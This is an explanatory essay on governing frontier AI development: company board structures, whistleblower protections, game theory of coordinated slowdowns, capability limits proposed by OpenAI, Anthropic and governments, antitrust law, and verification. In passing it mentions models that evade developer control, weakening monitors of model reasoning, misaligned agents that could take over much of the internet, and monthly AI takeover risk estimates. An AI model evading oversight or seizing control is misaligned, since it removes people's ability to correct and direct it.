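People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board was right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and a law firm's review later found that his conduct did not require his removal. But the episode showed that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to remove one. The employees decided the outcome by threatening to quit, because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. A company whose AI does most of the work could ignore such a threat, whichever side the staff took.

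Altman's 2026 principles omit the language about a fiduciary duty and the charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to success. In 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, and a safety committee can halt releases.

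Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the board. This arrangement is stronger on paper, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It has not faced a public conflict like OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether it would win one.

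Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public-benefit duty, and they need at least 2 percent of the stock, which would cost $40 billion at a company worth $2 trillion. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. Going public would add to the commercial pressure on these companies, but it would also let many more people sue to enforce the duty.

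Employees may notice a plot before any director does. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose equity under their exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists reported them. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk does not clearly cover a coup. For instance, it covers a model that evades its developer's control, whereas a model helping the chief executive seize power would be under that control. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report crimes to the authorities, although an employee may have trouble identifying the crime early enough.

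OpenAI now tells its models to flag compromised oversight, but that instruction will do little good if the warnings go only to the executives who compromised it. The board's safety committee and an outside auditor should also receive them, along with a log of every change to the model's rules. No single executive should be able to edit that log.

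## Can the leader get rivals and governments to slow down too?

A company that restrains itself gives up less if its rivals do the same. By late 2026 the heads of several leading companies had publicly supported slowing down, yet their models were still improving quickly. In *An Alien Mind*, for example, Pachocki says he does not think that greatly speeding up AI research is the right thing for the field to do collectively. OpenAI nevertheless aims its research at recursive self-improvement, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

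Suppose two companies each rate a joint slowdown at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 1. Both prefer the joint slowdown, but each should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so too. Adding more companies makes a joint slowdown harder, because any one of them can spoil it by racing. Economists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the other companies can solve it.

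If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by both slowing down. Information alone won't get them to slow down, so somebody has to penalize racing.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game the companies are in, because an executive has reason to praise a joint slowdown in either. It is safer to design an agreement for the harder case. It needs four things:

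- a common measure, so that everyone means the same thing by "too far";
- a trigger, meaning the result at which companies must slow or stop;
- a way to verify that they have done so;
- a cost for breaking the agreement.

The penalty for cheating has to be very high if cheating is hard to detect. If a violation is worth $5 billion to a company and the others have a 50 percent chance of discovering it, a fine must exceed $10 billion to deter it. At a 10 percent chance, it must exceed $50 billion. That is far above any fine in current AI law, so losing the right to train new models would probably deter companies better.

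### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. It left the details to later agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This is an unusually definite trigger. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and likely enough to succeed, and nobody could penalize it for deciding that no rival qualified. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. With OpenAI and Anthropic almost level, each could wait for the other to give up.

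Altman's 2026 principles omit the promise, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it, and a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### The search for a common measure

Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had "shared safety bars", standards that a developer must meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He did not say where the bars should be set.

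He also said the best argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against dangerous AI built by others. A joint slowdown would weaken this argument because dangerous systems would also arrive later, but attackers would still have the models that already exist.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies would not cross these limits until they understood their models' behavior and had better tools for monitoring them.

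Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It depends on the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI also published its own scores for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8. Ordinary perplexity cannot go below 1, so these scores must be on some other scale, and rivals would need the exact formula to compare their own scores.

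A developer can calculate perplexity during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, long before there is a finished product to test. Perplexity also tracks how capable models are when they do not reason in words. Better pretraining increases this capability, which worries Pachocki because OpenAI's monitors read the words a model reasons in.

But companies would have to use the same secret text, because a model predicts text too well if it saw that text in training. Perplexity also misses much of what reinforcement learning adds later, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models far more capable. The "other measurements" matter at least as much. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to manipulate. Such a score would measure what models can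 do, but only after training, so an agreement could sensibly use both perplexity and a combined score.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

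*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first limit might be close, since Pachocki had already reported that monitoring was becoming less dependable. OpenAI could make its proposal much more useful by announcing which monitoring result would make it stop.

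### From promises to laws

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September, he also wanted to slow AI progress. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

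*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has started working with such evaluators. This is the most useful step toward verification any of the companies has offered. Like bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, the evaluators can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products.

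In November Amodei added a small speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) specifies that Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining its next model, a stronger step than delaying a release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work and that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial".

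In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. He is right that this is short, but the rule could still be a useful trial. Anthropic will have to decide which uses count as capability research and keep records of them, and a longer waiting period would need the same preparation.

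Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. The bill Anthropic circulated was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

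Letting the government act only when catastrophe is imminent might stop one terrible model, but it is a poor way to trigger a slowdown, which has to begin while there is still time for safety work. It also seems to give the government less power than Amodei requested in June.

OpenAI wants national rules too. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) favors mandatory requirements for the few companies that build the most capable systems, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime. He also wants global standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's support makes a national law more likely, but neither company has published a numerical threshold at which it would have to stop.

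By contrast, the White House accord of September provides for audits but sets no limit on development for auditors to enforce. Its six signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

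### Agreements between governments

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
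- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the plan followed a warning from AISI that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could supply a measure. For now, the compact has no trigger or penalty, and G20 declarations do not bind the governments that sign them.

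*AI 2040*'s main proposal, Plan A, is a much more ambitious agreement between the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 and verify each other's compliance. Greenblatt used the same name for cooperation among many governments. He thought such cooperation was unlikely, but expected it to allow far more time for safety work than any company's lead could.

Penalties are the hardest part of such a deal. Neither government can fine the other, so the main deterrent is that a violation would restart the race, perhaps with sanctions or sabotage. A fixed date is easier to agree on than a scientific standard, but nobody knows whether researchers will have solved alignment by 2040.

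The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the United States could start at home, and it offers four tentative options:

1. A temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Fixed shares of computing power, such as at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
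3. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones they finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, which outside experts would estimate for each company.

The second option enforces the safety share by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from that work, since auditors may struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety to improve its models would also help its rivals, who could use what it published. However, companies may keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them.

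The third option works like Anthropic's 14-day wait but is about 20 times as long. The fourth is the most flexible, since a company could go faster by becoming safer, but it depends on estimates that nobody can yet make well. In the AI Futures Project's example, the government allows each company a 1 percent risk of AI takeover per month. With three companies, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months. The project concedes that this is enormous, but compares it with a 75 percent risk at full speed. It also warns that a government could misuse subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

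| Proposal | Measure | Trigger | Verification | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's own judgment | A careful rival is likely to succeed within two years | None | None |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not set | Companies check each other's safety claims | Not stated |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Perplexity at first | Not set; depends on monitoring | Not stated | Not stated |
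| Amodei's plan | Tests and risk assessments | Not set, apart from the 14-day wait | Embedded evaluators | Depends on future law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators' findings | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators, who need no license | A court could block the model |
| Manchester Compact | AISI is to propose standards | Not set | Independent experts | Not set |
| Plan A | Level of capability | No superintelligence before 2040 | Each government checks the other | The race probably resumes |
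| AI Futures Project's American rules | Computing shares, model age or estimated risk | The government decides when to start | Auditors with extensive access | Legal penalties |

### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay better products may look like a cartel, whatever their motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that banning competitive bidding protected public safety. European law can be just as strict about agreements to limit technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust.

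*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. They could pause separately under public pressure, agree collectively to pause, hire one auditor whose findings would bind them all, or be required to pause by law. The paper finds the idea promising but identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle.

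The two options in which companies contract with each other carry the most legal risk. A law avoids the problem, which is one reason Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Much useful cooperation, including shared safety research, common tests and incident reports, requires no promise to delay anything. OpenAI's charter promise could be harder to carry out legally, because two leading competitors that joined forces might need the same approval as a merger.

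The legal risk is a good reason to involve the government early, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because a company is free to slow down by itself or to lobby for a law that covers everyone.

### Verification and hidden projects

Inside one country, verification depends mostly on access to companies. Auditors can compare a company's electricity and chip use with its records, interview staff and test unreleased models. Employees may help. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter in July calling for the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

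Verification between countries is harder, because a government can hide a project and punish anyone who reveals it. Large data centers are difficult to hide, though, because they need huge amounts of electricity and many chips from a few suppliers. Inspectors could count chips without seeing a company's code, but they would need more intrusive checks to learn what the chips are doing.

An agreement to slow down has to let inspectors find a hidden project before it gets dangerously far ahead, but they don't have to catch every violation immediately. If a secret project had a tenth of a leading company's computing power and advanced a tenth as fast, it would need 30 months to make the progress the company normally makes in three. That would give inspectors a long time to find it. A stolen model or much more efficient methods could greatly shorten that time, so a slowdown also requires strong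 security.

IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now. The two countries have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Officials who have handled real incidents together would be better prepared to negotiate a pause, though a hotline can't verify one.

### Open-weight models

If the leading developers stop at a capability limit and others do not, open-weight models could reach that limit within months, and anyone could download the more capable models that followed.

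The AI Futures Project replies that slowing the leaders would also slow the followers, because Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and could steal American methods or models. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be, and a leader should not assume that open models will stop improving when its own models do.

Lehane does not want frontier safety rules to become a way of restricting open models, most of which compete on cost and control. One solution is to apply the same limit to every developer, whether it sells its models or gives them away. The limit would not affect most open models at first. But once developers approached it, it would matter more for open models, because nobody can recall one after its release.

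### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

Chinese critics object that a slowdown would preserve the American companies' lead. Amodei's plan gives them grounds for concern, because he argues that coordinated pacing would not require the United States to give up its lead, and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation.

The objection that a slowdown lets rivals catch up is stronger against some limits than others. Under a fixed ceiling, such as a perplexity score that nobody may beat, a company five months behind can catch up in about five months. A common speed limit preserves the lead. If everyone may gain at most seven points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a leader that gains all seven keeps its five-point lead. Export controls can also preserve a lead under a fixed ceiling, because a follower without enough chips may not reach the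 ceiling for years.

History suggests unequal limits do not last. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japan accepted this but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would withdraw.

A ceiling would probably last longer, but the leader would have to accept losing its lead. It might accept this if it believed the ceiling would hold, since a lead is worth less when nobody can use it to build something decisive. China would also need a reason to sign beyond the chance to catch up. The United States could offer safety methods. It could also loosen restrictions on chips, but only as inspections proved reliable, because more chips would make cheating easier.

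### What a leader can do alone

A leading developer can publish evidence that others would find hard to dismiss, including failed safety tests, incident reports and the abilities of unreleased models. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores is a good start. Evidence of danger is most persuasive when it hurts the company that publishes it and outsiders can check it. The leader can also give away its safety methods, so that rivals lose less by slowing down and can keep their promises more easily.

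Amodei describes another way to influence competitors. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leader, whose success also speeds up the field. It probably works well for practices that are easy to adopt and attract staff, but it's less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

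The leader could announce that it will train nothing beyond a stated limit as long as five named rivals accept the same limit and admit the same evaluators. It risks little by making this offer, because it is free to continue if they refuse. The rivals would have to say whether they really want a joint slowdown. The leader should clear the wording with competition authorities before announcing the offer.

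In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies manage a slowdown at all. He accepts that competition for money can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's plan, perhaps because they really agree with it or perhaps because they are confident the rules will suit them. A leader can address some of this suspicion by supporting limits it did not write, accepting inspectors it did not choose, and backing a ceiling that would let its rivals catch up.
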